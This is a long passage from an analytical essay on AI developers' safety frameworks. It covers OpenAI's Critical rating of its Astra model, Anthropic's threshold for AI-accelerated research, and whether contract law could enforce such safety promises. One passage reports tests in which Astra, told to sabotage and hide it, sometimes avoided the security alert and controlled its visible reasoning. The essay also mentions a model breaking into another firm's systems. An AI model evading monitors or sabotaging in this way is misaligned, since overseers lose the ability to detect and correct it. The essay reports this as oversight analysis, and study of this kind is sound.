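OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI wrote there that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. The *Safety* page of its newsroom lists no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. A post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*,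 discusses similar topics, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release.

One good side of the delay is that OpenAI did not lower the Critical threshold or delete the halt when they became inconvenient, which the theory of unilateral revision suggests it might have done. But as long as the Critical standard remains unwritten, OpenAI can decide for each model what the standard requires.

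### Whether the promise changed what OpenAI did

OpenAI gave overlapping explanations for the pause. According to Fortune, it told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune linked the pause to the framework's commitment. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. It gave no start date in either announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-week pause began before or after the company had doubts about Astra.

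The incident would probably have led to some pause even without a framework. A company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has its own reasons to secure its research clusters, including its reputation and the risk of another breach.

The monitoring rules give better evidence that the framework mattered. OpenAI already required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. After concluding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra because of the possible rating. A different model had caused the incident, so the incident alone does not explain why OpenAI singled out Astra.

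So the promise probably made the precautions for Astra stricter, and the incident probably accounts for much of the general pause in training. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The company therefore bore part of *c*, the cost of the pause in the earlier example, although that example assumed a complete stop and OpenAI never stopped completely.

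The halt clause seems to have done less to make OpenAI prepare in advance. The company had known since at least April 2025 that it needed safeguards for Critical models, yet it did much of the work of isolating workloads and extending monitoring in the weeks around the Astra finding. This fits the prediction that a developer will prepare too little if it can decide when a halt ends. The work may also have come late partly because the incident revealed weaknesses OpenAI had not known about.

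### Who decided that Astra was safe enough

Under the framework, the chief executive or a designate has the final say unless the board reverses the decision. In its four announcements from 7 August to 3 September, OpenAI did not name the person or body that approved the safeguards. In the 1 September announcement, it wrote only "we believe" when stating that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

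The public therefore cannot tell whether the advisory group was unanimous, whether the chief executive followed its advice, or whether the board committee looked at the decision before the release. OpenAI may have followed its procedure exactly, but outsiders cannot check, because they have no record of the most important decision yet made under the framework.

OpenAI disclosed more about why it rated Astra Critical. Its own experts gave the model a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because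 some systems might still have the flaws.

Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have used Irregular's result to argue against it. The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and reasonable people could disagree over how many that means. OpenAI applied the rating anyway, which counts in its favour. Its decision also fits Karnofsky's argument about Anthropic's old policy, that a harsh consequence puts pressure on the assessment. OpenAI could end its halt by approving its own safeguards, so an honest finding meant a halt of weeks. If the rating had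 meant stopping until a regulator was satisfied, OpenAI would have been more tempted to read "many" strictly.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could see when OpenAI published its findings and released the model, but they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of which workloads had stopped, when they restarted, and whether they met the new controls.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that on 1 September OpenAI declined to tell reporters when the general release would come. The release came two days later, and OpenAI published the full system card the same day, so the public could not examine the evidence in time to influence the decision.

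On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but about one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection. Other layers might catch those requests. The main difficulty was that OpenAI's 1 September announcement gave the score without the threshold of effectiveness that the framework requires OpenAI to set for each safeguard, so readers could not tell whether Astra was safe enough.

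OpenAI also disclosed evidence that weakened its own case. Part of its monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was better at controlling this reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers asked the models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team. A specialised monitor that could see everything the model did caught nearly all such attempts.

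OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It also notes that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attacked a forbidden part of the test system in more than half of attempts, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

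In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The sentence gives no figure for the limit, so OpenAI would have to interpret this new promise later, even as it was dealing with an earlier unfinished one.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Astra's system card also covers AI research, reporting that Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. This was below the score that OpenAI takes as a sign of its High level for self-improvement. Tests like this measure what one model can do, whereas Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast AI is progressing and how much of that speed comes from AI.

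Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy measured AI-accelerated progress as two years of progress in one year, which amounts to doubling the average speed of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic later revised the definition, and by November its threshold for such progress applied if the company either observed or expected the speed-up.

Including expected progress makes the threshold stricter, because Anthropic has to act before the acceleration shows up in its results. But it also makes the threshold harder to verify. Outsiders with the right data could check a claim about last year's progress, while a forecast depends on unreleased models and the judgement of the people building them.

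On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

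Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on anything it had already seen current models do.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement are compatible. METR found that a doubling had already happened, but only on well-specified tasks, which leave out much of what researchers do. It also measured the doubling against 2024 and 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's figure and still deny that current models had caused the acceleration its policy describes. The timing suggests that METR's work may have prompted the announcement, but a company preparing to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to keep its filing up to date.

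### What followed from crossing it

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. If a model past the threshold counts as "highly capable", the commitments that depend on competitors apply, but they require a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that every competitor is careful.

Anthropic probably could not show that it was clearly ahead. Later in November OpenAI published data on how well its models predict unseen text, a basic measure of progress in training. METR calculated that the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This would make it hard for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that no competitor was close, though it does not establish that OpenAI's models had sped up research enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic would need strong evidence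 about each competitor's safeguards to find that all of them were careful, and few companies could ever have such evidence.

Most of Anthropic's remaining duties were ones it already had. It had to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish regular risk reports, acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its models, and get approval from the board and the Trust if its case for going ahead relied heavily on the risks posed by rivals.

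On 30 November, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced its pause in the general release of new advanced models. The threshold may have contributed to that decision, since the policy says that Anthropic will "strongly consider" pausing even when no commitment requires it to. But a promise to consider pausing can explain almost any later decision, including a decision to continue releasing them. The clearest effect was that Anthropic had to state publicly whether it had met the threshold.

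Anthropic also decided for itself that it had met the threshold. METR had no vote, but unlike any outsider in the Astra case, it had enough internal data to contradict the company's account of how fast it was moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a threshold about the speed of AI research, but it means that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

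Even METR may find later judgements harder. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It reported that the length of the tasks, largely in software, that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would mean about tenfold growth in a year.

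## How courts treat agreements to agree

OpenAI released Astra before it had written the general Critical standard that its framework called for. If someone had asked a court to enforce the promise to halt, the judge would first have had to decide whether it was definite enough. English and American courts have faced that question for generations, mostly in disputes over goods, rent and the sale of businesses. Comparing those cases with a framework means assuming that someone gave the developer something in return for its promise and can sue on it, which is doubtful.

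An agreement to agree leaves an essential term, such as the price, for the parties to settle later. Under the doctrine of indefiniteness, a court will not enforce a promise if it cannot work out what the promisor committed to do. A judge who invented the missing term would hold the parties to a bargain they never made, but always refusing to enforce such agreements would let them escape serious deals whenever the market turned against them.

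### Tents, rent and a photography business

After the First World War, a firm of contractors agreed to buy all the surplus tents that a British government board made available up to March 1923, and put down £1,000 as security. The two sides were to agree on prices, payment dates and delivery periods as the tents became available. In 1922 the board rejected the contractors' offers and said it no longer considered itself bound. The contractors sued in *May & Butcher Ltd v The King* (1934), which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1929.

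The contractors argued that they should pay a reasonable price, since the Sale of Goods Act 1893 required one when a contract did not settle the price. Viscount Dunedin answered, in a passage the barrister Simon Hill quotes in *Contract Formation* (2025), that the Act applied when the parties had said nothing about the price, but these parties had written that they would agree on it. A price set by a jury would contradict what they had signed. The contract also had an arbitration clause, but the trial judge had held that it did not cover disagreements over terms the parties had yet to settle.

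New York's highest court treated a shop lease similarly in *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981). The delicatessen had a five-year lease at a rent that rose from $500 to $650 a month, with a right to renew for five more years "at annual rentals to be agreed upon". The landlord asked for at least $900. The tenant's appraiser put the market rent at $545.41, and the tenant asked the courts to impose that figure or another reasonable one. The court refused because neither side had agreed to accept a rent chosen by a judge. It added that a formula in the lease or an outside measure, such as the consumer price index, would have been enough. One judge dissented and would have let the courts set a reasonable rent so that the tenant did not lose the renewal.

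In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords also rejected a more modest claim, that the other side had to keep negotiating. The Walfords wanted to buy a photographic processing business and its premises for £2 million. The owners promised to stop dealing with anyone else if the Walfords' bank confirmed that it would finance the purchase. It did, but the owners sold to a company linked to their auditors for the same price. The Walfords said the business was worth about £3 million and claimed the difference. They argued that the owners had to keep negotiating in good faith for as long as they wanted to sell.

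Lord Ackner thought a duty to negotiate in good faith unworkable. Negotiators may walk away, or threaten to, in the hope of a better offer. A seller under such a duty would never know when it could stop negotiating, and a court could hardly judge whether its reasons for stopping were proper. The owners could have made a binding promise not to deal with others for a fixed period, but they had set no period. The Walfords kept only £700, for expenses wasted because of the owners' misrepresentations.

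Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, call the decision's reasoning faulty and point to later English decisions about mediation, which suggest that the Lords' fears were exaggerated. Tompkinson and Bueno (2009), in *Enforcing agreements*, describe several Court of Appeal decisions that distinguished the case and enforced clauses requiring negotiation. *Walford* is probably safest as authority where the parties, like those in the case, have no wider contract.

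### Timber and orange pulp

Three years after the tents case, the House of Lords enforced a contract that looked almost as vague. In *Hillas & Co Ltd v Arcos Ltd* (1932), an English timber merchant had bought 22,000 standards (a measure of timber) of Russian softwood "of fair specification" for the 1930 season from Arcos, the Soviet government's trading company in Britain. The merchant also had an option to buy 100,000 standards for 1931 at 5% below the official price list. Arcos then sold the entire 1931 output to someone else.

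Arcos first claimed that the parties had cancelled the option, but a jury disagreed. It argued that the option was too vague to be a contract only when a second judge was assessing damages. The Lords restored an award of £30,000. Lord Wright reasoned that both sides had meant to make a contract and thought they had made one, so a court should read their words fairly and not hunt for defects. Traders who plan a season ahead cannot list every size and quality, and the law can supply what is reasonable. The parties had also carried out the 1930 purchase, on the same loose description, without serious difficulty. The option also tied its price to the official list. Arcos had issued that list in earlier years, but it covered the whole trade, so Arcos could not easily have raised the price for one customer.

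American legislators went further than the Lords. Section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, *Open Price Term*, is part of a model law that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods. If a buyer and seller intend to be bound but fail to agree on a price they left open, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. If they left one party to set the price, that party must do so in good faith. If they intended not to be bound until they had agreed on the price, there is no contract. The delicatessen could not rely on this section because its dispute concerned a shop lease, not a sale of goods.

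The rule about a price that one party fixes is the closest match to a frontier safety framework, because a developer promises to choose safeguards itself rather than agree on them with anyone. Viscount Dunedin's worry that two free parties may never agree therefore hardly arises. The danger is that the developer will choose whatever suits it. A court can police a seller's choice of price fairly easily by comparing it with other sellers' prices.

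A dispute over *wesos*, a liquid made by washing leftover orange pulp, shows how much depends on such a comparison. *Pulp fiction when is an agreement not an agreement* is an account of the case by Blake Morgan, the firm that represented the winning party, the supplier KSY Juice Blends. In 2018 KSY agreed to sell Citrosuco 1,200 tonnes a year for three years. They fixed the price for 400 tonnes and left the other 800 "at open price to be fixed latest by December of the previous year". They had made two similar contracts in 2017 and performed both. Then Citrosuco needed less wesos and began to decline deliveries, and the companies did not agree on a price for the 800 tonnes in any year. KSY ended the contract in 2020 and sued.

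The trial judge accepted that both companies had meant to trade the full quantity, but held that the deal for two-thirds of it was a mere agreement to agree. The Court of Appeal reversed this in June 2025. As Hill explains, the question was whether the parties had meant to remain free to agree or disagree according to their own commercial interests. If so, a court could not enforce the agreement. If they had meant to be bound, the court could infer that they would trade at a reasonable or market price unless they agreed on another.

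KSY's strongest point was that wesos had no transparent market of its own. If the parties had known that there was no readily available way to find a reasonable price, they could not have meant a court to find one. But the price of wesos followed that of frozen orange juice concentrate, which did have a transparent market, so a court could find a reasonable price. The UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GmbH* in September 2025 because the case raised no point of law of general public importance.

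The Court of Appeal contrasted this with *Morris v Swanton Care*, a 2018 case about the sale of a business. One party had the option to provide services for four years and then for any further period the parties "reasonably" agreed. The option was unenforceable beyond the four years because the two sides had different commercial interests in an extension, and the court saw no benchmark for choosing a period without taking part in the bargaining.

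Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its tests for ASL-4 had a deadline, as did the clause about orange pulp. A judge might well have found that Anthropic had missed it. But if the plaintiff had asked for the tests themselves, the judge would have had no related market from which to work out what they should contain.

### A binding duty to negotiate

Some American courts take a middle course, enforcing an obligation to negotiate but not the whole deal. The best-known example is *Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association v. Tribune Co.* (1987), a decision by Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in New York. Tribune, which owned the *New York Daily News*, was selling the newspaper's building and wanted to borrow $76 million at the same time. Teachers, a pension insurer, offered a 14-year loan at 15.25% and wrote that Tribune's signature would create a "binding agreement".

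Tribune's outside lawyer advised against signing those words. But five other lenders had already turned the loan down, so Tribune's treasurer signed anyway, adding that the loan was subject to board approval and satisfactory documents. Interest rates then fell sharply. Tribune refused to proceed unless it could back out if its accountants required the loan to appear on its balance sheet. The letters the two sides had exchanged did not contain that condition.

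Leval distinguished two types of binding preliminary agreement, which lawyers now call Type I and Type II. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything that needs negotiating and only want a more formal document, so the deal already binds them. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the main terms and committed to negotiate the rest in good faith. They may honestly fail to agree, but neither may abandon the deal or insist on conditions that conflict with it. Leval found that Tribune had made a Type II agreement and broken it.

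A plaintiff who proves such a breach still has to prove the loss it caused. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins U.S.A.* (2002), Baskin Robbins agreed in a letter to sell Kevin Copeland the equipment in a factory for $1.3 million and to buy seven million gallons of ice cream from the factory over three years, "subject to a separate co-packing agreement and negotiated pricing". Copeland paid a $3,000 deposit. They still had to agree on how to calculate the price, which flavours to make, the quality standards and who would pay for spoiled ice cream. Two months later Baskin Robbins returned the deposit and ended talks on the ice cream purchase because its parent company had changed its strategy.

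The California Court of Appeal held that a promise to negotiate can be a binding contract. It rejected the idea, central to *Walford*, that a court cannot judge good faith in bargaining, observing that jurors take part in some form of negotiation nearly every day. But it limited the remedy to reliance damages, which repay what the plaintiff spent or lost by relying on the promise. Copeland had asked for expectation damages, the profits from the completed deal, and lost because nobody could know what the final terms would have been or whether the parties would have agreed on any.

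Delaware's Supreme Court allowed expectation damages in *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2013). SIGA had worked out a two-page list of terms, marked "non-binding", for licensing its experimental smallpox drug to PharmAthene. In later loan and merger agreements, the companies promised to negotiate a licence in good faith, in accordance with those terms, if the merger failed. The drug's prospects improved, the merger fell through, and SIGA demanded far more, including $100 million upfront instead of $6 million. The court held that a plaintiff can recover its lost profits if the trial judge finds that the parties would have reached agreement but for the defendant's bad faith. In 2015 it upheld an award of $113 million plus interest.

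Copeland and PharmAthene differ partly because of their evidence. PharmAthene had a list of economic terms that both companies had accepted as the basis for a licence, while Copeland had only an alleged oral agreement on price, with no settled way to calculate the cost. The two states' rules also differ, and New York's is closer to California's. In *Goodstein Construction Corp. v. City of New York* (1992), New York's highest court refused lost profits to a developer that had only a contract to negotiate.

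| Law | Essential term left for later agreement | Promise to negotiate in good faith | Damages for breaking that promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Fails unless a court can infer an objective standard that the parties meant to apply | A bare promise fails, though courts have enforced some clauses in commercial contracts | None for a bare promise |
| New York | Fails without a formula or outside standard, but sales of goods follow section 2-305 | Can be binding if the parties intended it | Reliance |
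| Delaware | Usually fails, but sales of goods follow section 2-305 | Binding if express | Lost profits, if the parties would otherwise have agreed |
| California | Usually fails, but sales of goods follow section 2-305 and a court has upheld a lease renewal at a rent to be agreed | Binding | Reliance |

In *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements* (2007), Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott found that American courts seldom compensate people for money they spend before any preliminary agreement, although some scholars had argued that courts were widening liability for broken-off negotiations. Courts are more willing to protect people who have agreed on the outline of a project and on what each will invest, but cannot yet write the full terms because they don't know which version of the project will be profitable.

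Schwartz and Scott argue that parties make agreements to agree because investing early is valuable. If both sides start work at once, they learn sooner whether the project is worth pursuing. But each would like the other to go first, because the one that waits risks less and can bargain harder once its partner has spent money. Schwartz and Scott therefore favour reliance damages for a party that invested as agreed while the other held back.

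By their argument, a developer that promises to write a standard later may be at fault if it delays the work. Suppose a government institute pays for staff to check a developer's future safeguards, as the two had agreed, but the developer puts off specifying them. A court would struggle to judge whether the eventual standard was strict enough, but it could much more easily find that the developer had not started the work on time.

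### Two framework clauses before a judge

Two promises from safety frameworks show how these rules might apply. Until June 2026, xAI promised to deploy a system only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK test. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, as judged by its own leadership.

A judge would start with whether the developer meant to be bound. A detailed text is not enough to show this. Jones Day's *Contract Law Update* describes a detailed term sheet for a loan that a court held not to be binding, because the credit would become available only after the parties completed the final documents. Neither xAI nor OpenAI used words as plain as the "binding agreement" in the Tribune case, and OpenAI calls its framework a living document. xAI's number helps a plaintiff a little, because a company that wants to keep its freedom need not name one.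 Judges also consider what people said around the time of the deal, so Anthropic employees' repeated assurances that its policy bound the company would be useful evidence in a case against Anthropic.

Judged by whether it gives a court an objective standard, the xAI clause is hardly an agreement to agree. The parties could disagree about which version of the test to use, how many times to run it, and what instructions to give the model beforehand. A court could settle these points by looking at how researchers normally run the test, much as the House of Lords relied on the practice of the timber trade to interpret "fair specification". An expert could then repeat the test and report the score.

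"Sufficiently minimize" is much harder for a court to interpret. Following the orange pulp case, OpenAI's opponent would look for a related benchmark, perhaps the safeguards that rival developers use for similar models. But the published frameworks differ widely, and careful experts could disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The problem resembles the one in *Morris v Swanton Care*, except that the missing term is a level of risk rather than a number of years. An English or New York judge might well decide that the text provides no right answer.

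The case might not end there, because OpenAI left the decision to itself rather than to a future agreement. Section 2-305 would require a seller in that position to act in good faith, but the section covers prices and would apply to a safety promise only by analogy. English courts have a similar rule for contracts of all kinds. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer with the power to decide a question under a contract had to decide it honestly and rationally. Under that rule, OpenAI would win if it had considered the right evidence and reached a conclusion that a sensible developer could reach, even if that conclusion was wrong.

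The plaintiff might have a stronger claim under the smaller duties around the standard. For example, a judge can determine whether OpenAI set the required threshold of effectiveness for Astra's refusals, and whether Astra met it, without deciding what counts as safe enough.

An outside decision-maker would remove much of the vagueness. Viscount Dunedin accepted that parties can leave a price to a third person, because the price then no longer depends on their agreement. English courts will enforce such an arrangement even if one side obstructs it. Estates Gazette reports a case in which tenants had an option to buy their premises at a price set by two valuers, one appointed by each side. The landlords refused to appoint theirs, and the House of Lords enforced the option anyway. If OpenAI had promised that an independent auditor would decide whether its safeguards were sufficient, it could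 not avoid that promise simply by never hiring one.

A drafter can also specify what happens if nobody fills the gap. The English judge George Leggatt noted in a 2018 lecture, *Negotiation in Good Faith*, that some clauses requiring negotiations when circumstances change provide for a failure to agree. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level works this way, so the missing standard does not make the halt itself too vague to enforce. A court would still have to decide what "further development" covers, which is an ordinary question of interpretation.

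In doubtful cases, courts often enforce an agreement if the parties have already performed part of it. In *Foley v Classique Coaches*, a 1934 case that Hill summarises, a bus company had bought land and agreed to buy its petrol from the seller at prices "to be agreed" from time to time. The Court of Appeal enforced the petrol agreement because the two had already traded under it, the land sale was part of the same deal, and they had an arbitration clause. By contrast, in *BJ Aviation v Pool Aviation* (2002), an airport operator wanted a new seven-year term "subject to the re-negotiation of the rent". The court refused because the new term could not begin until the parties had agreed on the rent.

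A customer who had paid for several years of service because of either clause would be closer to the bus company than to the airport operator. For OpenAI's clause, the company's own conduct might matter even more. Past dealings can give a vague term a meaning, as the 1930 season did in *Hillas*. OpenAI has now stated that its safeguards for Astra met the standard. If it released an equally dangerous model with much weaker safeguards, a plaintiff could cite the Astra safeguards as evidence of how OpenAI itself understood the standard. But one release is weak evidence of a practice, and OpenAI could reply that the new model needed different protections.

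The last obstacle is the remedy. Under the xAI clause, a court could forbid deployment until the system passed the test, and anyone could see whether xAI had obeyed. Damages would be harder to award, because few plaintiffs could prove what a dishonest answer had cost them. A judge would be more reluctant to order OpenAI to install "sufficient" safeguards than to block xAI's deployment. The New York court in the delicatessen case insisted more strongly on definite terms because the tenant wanted an order to perform, not just damages.

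*Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), from the same court, suggests a more realistic remedy. A student's score on a college entrance exam had risen by 410 points on the second attempt, and the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the exam. Its contract allowed it to cancel a doubtful score but required it to consider the student's evidence. The court found that the company had not considered the evidence in good faith and ordered it to do so, but did not order it to release the score. A judge could similarly order OpenAI to redo an assessment and consider the evidence it had ignored, while leaving the decision about the model to OpenAI.

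A plaintiff who wanted money instead could usually recover only reliance damages. These might cover the cost of moving to another supplier, or of training staff for checks that never took place. To recover more under Delaware's rule, a plaintiff would need something like PharmAthene's list of terms. An internal draft of the missing standard might be enough if it showed what the developer had been ready to adopt before the cost became clear.

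## Who could sue over a published framework

A promise can be definite without anyone being entitled to enforce it. Each developer is the only party to its framework, so a plaintiff needs some other connection to the text, such as a contract that includes the framework, a decision the plaintiff made in reliance on it, or a false statement in it.

### Customers and the missing exchange

A business that pays for Claude or ChatGPT has a contract with the developer, and its payment is consideration for whatever that contract promises. To sue over the framework, the business would have to show that the framework is one of those promises. This is difficult because companies usually sell software under standard terms with a clause making them the entire agreement, which excludes promises made elsewhere. A large customer could negotiate to have the framework written into its contract, but a monthly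 subscriber could not.

The developer could also argue that its promise is illusory, meaning that it isn't binding because the developer can choose whether to perform it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court used an example from a leading treatise, in which someone who promises to do a thing later "if I want to when the time arrives" has promised nothing. A framework that its maker can rewrite at any time comes close to this. But the court distinguished an unlimited power to change a promise from one limited by requirements such as fairness and reasonable notice. Anthropic's board vote and public log are limits of this kind, and a judge could read similar limits into OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

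A customer who got past both objections would still have to prove a loss. Someone who uses a model to write code gets the same code whether or not the developer tested whether the model could help with biological weapons.

### Reliance without a bargain

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even if nobody gave anything in return for it. This rule, called promissory estoppel, is usually stated as it appears in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow. The promisor must have had reason to expect that the promise would lead someone to act or hold back, and the promise must have had that effect. The court must also find that only enforcement can avoid injustice, and it may limit the remedy.

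Critics report that Anthropic employees often described its policy as binding, and one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled them saying that outsiders should hold the company to it. If these reports are accurate, Anthropic had good reason to expect people to rely on its old promise to pause.

Showing that the reliance was reasonable is harder, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. A judge would probably expect someone planning a career around the policy to have noticed this. Employees' assurances might persuade a judge otherwise, especially if a recruiter gave them to a candidate who had asked about it.

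Even a successful claimant might recover little. In *Kajima v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a builder had relied on a transport authority's promise to give a contract to the lowest responsible bidder. The California Supreme Court let the builder recover the cost of preparing its bid but not its lost profits. On that approach, a researcher who moved to San Francisco because of a safety policy might recover the cost of the move, but would be unlikely to get an order requiring the company to pause. English law is even less generous, because since *Combe v Combe* (1951) a promise without consideration ordinarily cannot support a claim, though it can serve as a defence to one.

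### Pacific Bell's promise to its managers

Employees have a better chance of proving that a contract exists, because American courts may treat a company policy as part of the terms of employment. The employer makes a promise, and the employee accepts it and gives consideration by continuing to work. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract because only one side makes a promise.

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a California telephone company, adopted an employment security policy for its managers. If a manager's job disappeared, the company would offer retraining and another management post. It would keep the policy in place "so long as" no change materially affected the achievement of its business plan. An explanatory note added that this condition was "not intended to be an 'easy out' for the company" and referred to a serious financial situation.

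In January 1990 Pacific Bell's chief executive warned managers that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy the following April to become more flexible and competitive. It replaced the policy with a layoff programme that included severance pay, and it improved the pensions of managers who stayed. Sixty former managers sued, but fifty-two lost because they had signed away their claims, leaving eight. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the serious change described in its policy had happened. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court to decide whether the company could end the policy anyway.

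The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Pacific Bell could end the policy. An employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and does not take away vested benefits, such as a pension already earned. The employer does not have to give employees anything in return for the change, because those who stay accept the new terms just as they accepted the old ones. The managers objected that a promise Pacific Bell could withdraw would be illusory. The majority answered that the promise had value to them because the company had to obey the policy for as long as it was in force.

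The managers also argued that "so long as" fixed how long the promise would last. The majority replied that a condition sets a contract's duration only if it describes an ascertainable event that necessarily ends the contract. In its view, nobody could reasonably measure a change that materially affected a business plan.

Chief Justice Ronald George dissented, noting that Pacific Bell had never called the condition impossible to measure and had repeatedly conceded that it had not occurred. He warned that an employer could now offer job security when workers were scarce and withdraw it in a downturn, when employees needed it most. A company that wanted to end the promise could stop offering it to new employees and pay existing ones to give it up. The dissent would have required renegotiation where the majority allowed unilateral revision. Arizona's highest court had required employees' consent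 in a similar case, *Demasse v. ITT*, a year before. George's reading of the condition is more convincing because judges often have to decide whether a business has suffered a serious setback. But the majority's view is the law in California, and the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* and ruled for the company.

An Anthropic employee who sued over the removal of the pause commitment would have to meet the same test. Anthropic dropped its commitment after 29 months, whereas Pacific Bell had kept its policy for six years. The employee's best argument would be the lack of notice, since Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect and Pacific Bell announced its change more than five months ahead.

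The employee would first have to show that the safety policy was part of the employment contract. In the earlier cases the California court relied on, the employer had promised the employee a significant benefit, such as severance pay or protection from demotion, but a pause mainly protects the public. Anthropic's separate policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation is much closer to those cases, because an employee punished for reporting a violation would have lost something the company had promised them personally.

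Under the majority's rule, a developer breaches a promise if it breaks a commitment while the old text is in force, but does nothing wrong if it first rewrites the text and gives enough notice. This creates an awkward incentive, since a well-advised company would weaken an inconvenient commitment before a model reached the threshold.

### Changes posted without notice

*Douglas v. US District Court* (2007) limits a company's ability to change a contract without telling the customer. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, which later sold the business to Talk America. Talk America added charges, a ban on class actions, an arbitration clause and a choice of New York law, and posted the revised contract on its website. Douglas paid automatically by credit card and kept using the service for four years before learning of the extra charges. When he brought a class action,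 the trial court sent the dispute to arbitration under the new terms.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, reasoning that parties to a contract "have no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2007). A revised contract is only an offer, and people cannot accept an offer they do not know about. According to Stanford CIS (2007), an internet law centre, no federal appeals court had considered the question before. The court did not explain what proper notice would be (internetcases, *New provisions in online terms of service of no effect without notice*).

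If a framework were part of someone's contract, the developer would take a risk under *Douglas* by revising it without notice. After Meta's unmarked change in March 2025, for example, a customer with a contractual right to the old text could have argued that it still applied. Anthropic's marked-up comparisons would probably count as notice to anyone who received them, but under *Douglas* a customer would not have to check the policy page for them.

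The case does not help a reader who has no contract with the developer. The court refused to hold Douglas to new burdens that Talk America wanted to impose. Someone suing over a framework wants to hold the developer to its earlier commitments, and must first show that the developer was obligated to keep them.

### What became of OpenAI's founding promises

Unlike most readers of a framework, Elon Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars. He argued that the gifts were conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit working for the benefit of humanity. The evidence included emails among the founders and OpenAI's early public statements. If these created a charitable trust, the people running OpenAI had a legal duty to use the money for that purpose.

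In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, partly because it was unclear whether the emails and other documents had created a binding duty. She later found enough evidence for a trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, which left open whether OpenAI's founding statements bound it. Musk was a major donor, so the fact that his case reached trial is little evidence that people who only trusted a developer's statements could get as far.

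In California, a plaintiff usually has four years to sue on a written contract and three to sue for fraud. The fraud period starts when the plaintiff discovers the fraud or should have discovered it. Openly announcing a change to a framework therefore starts that period, while a developer that changes the text silently may still face claims years later.

### Present facts and future intentions

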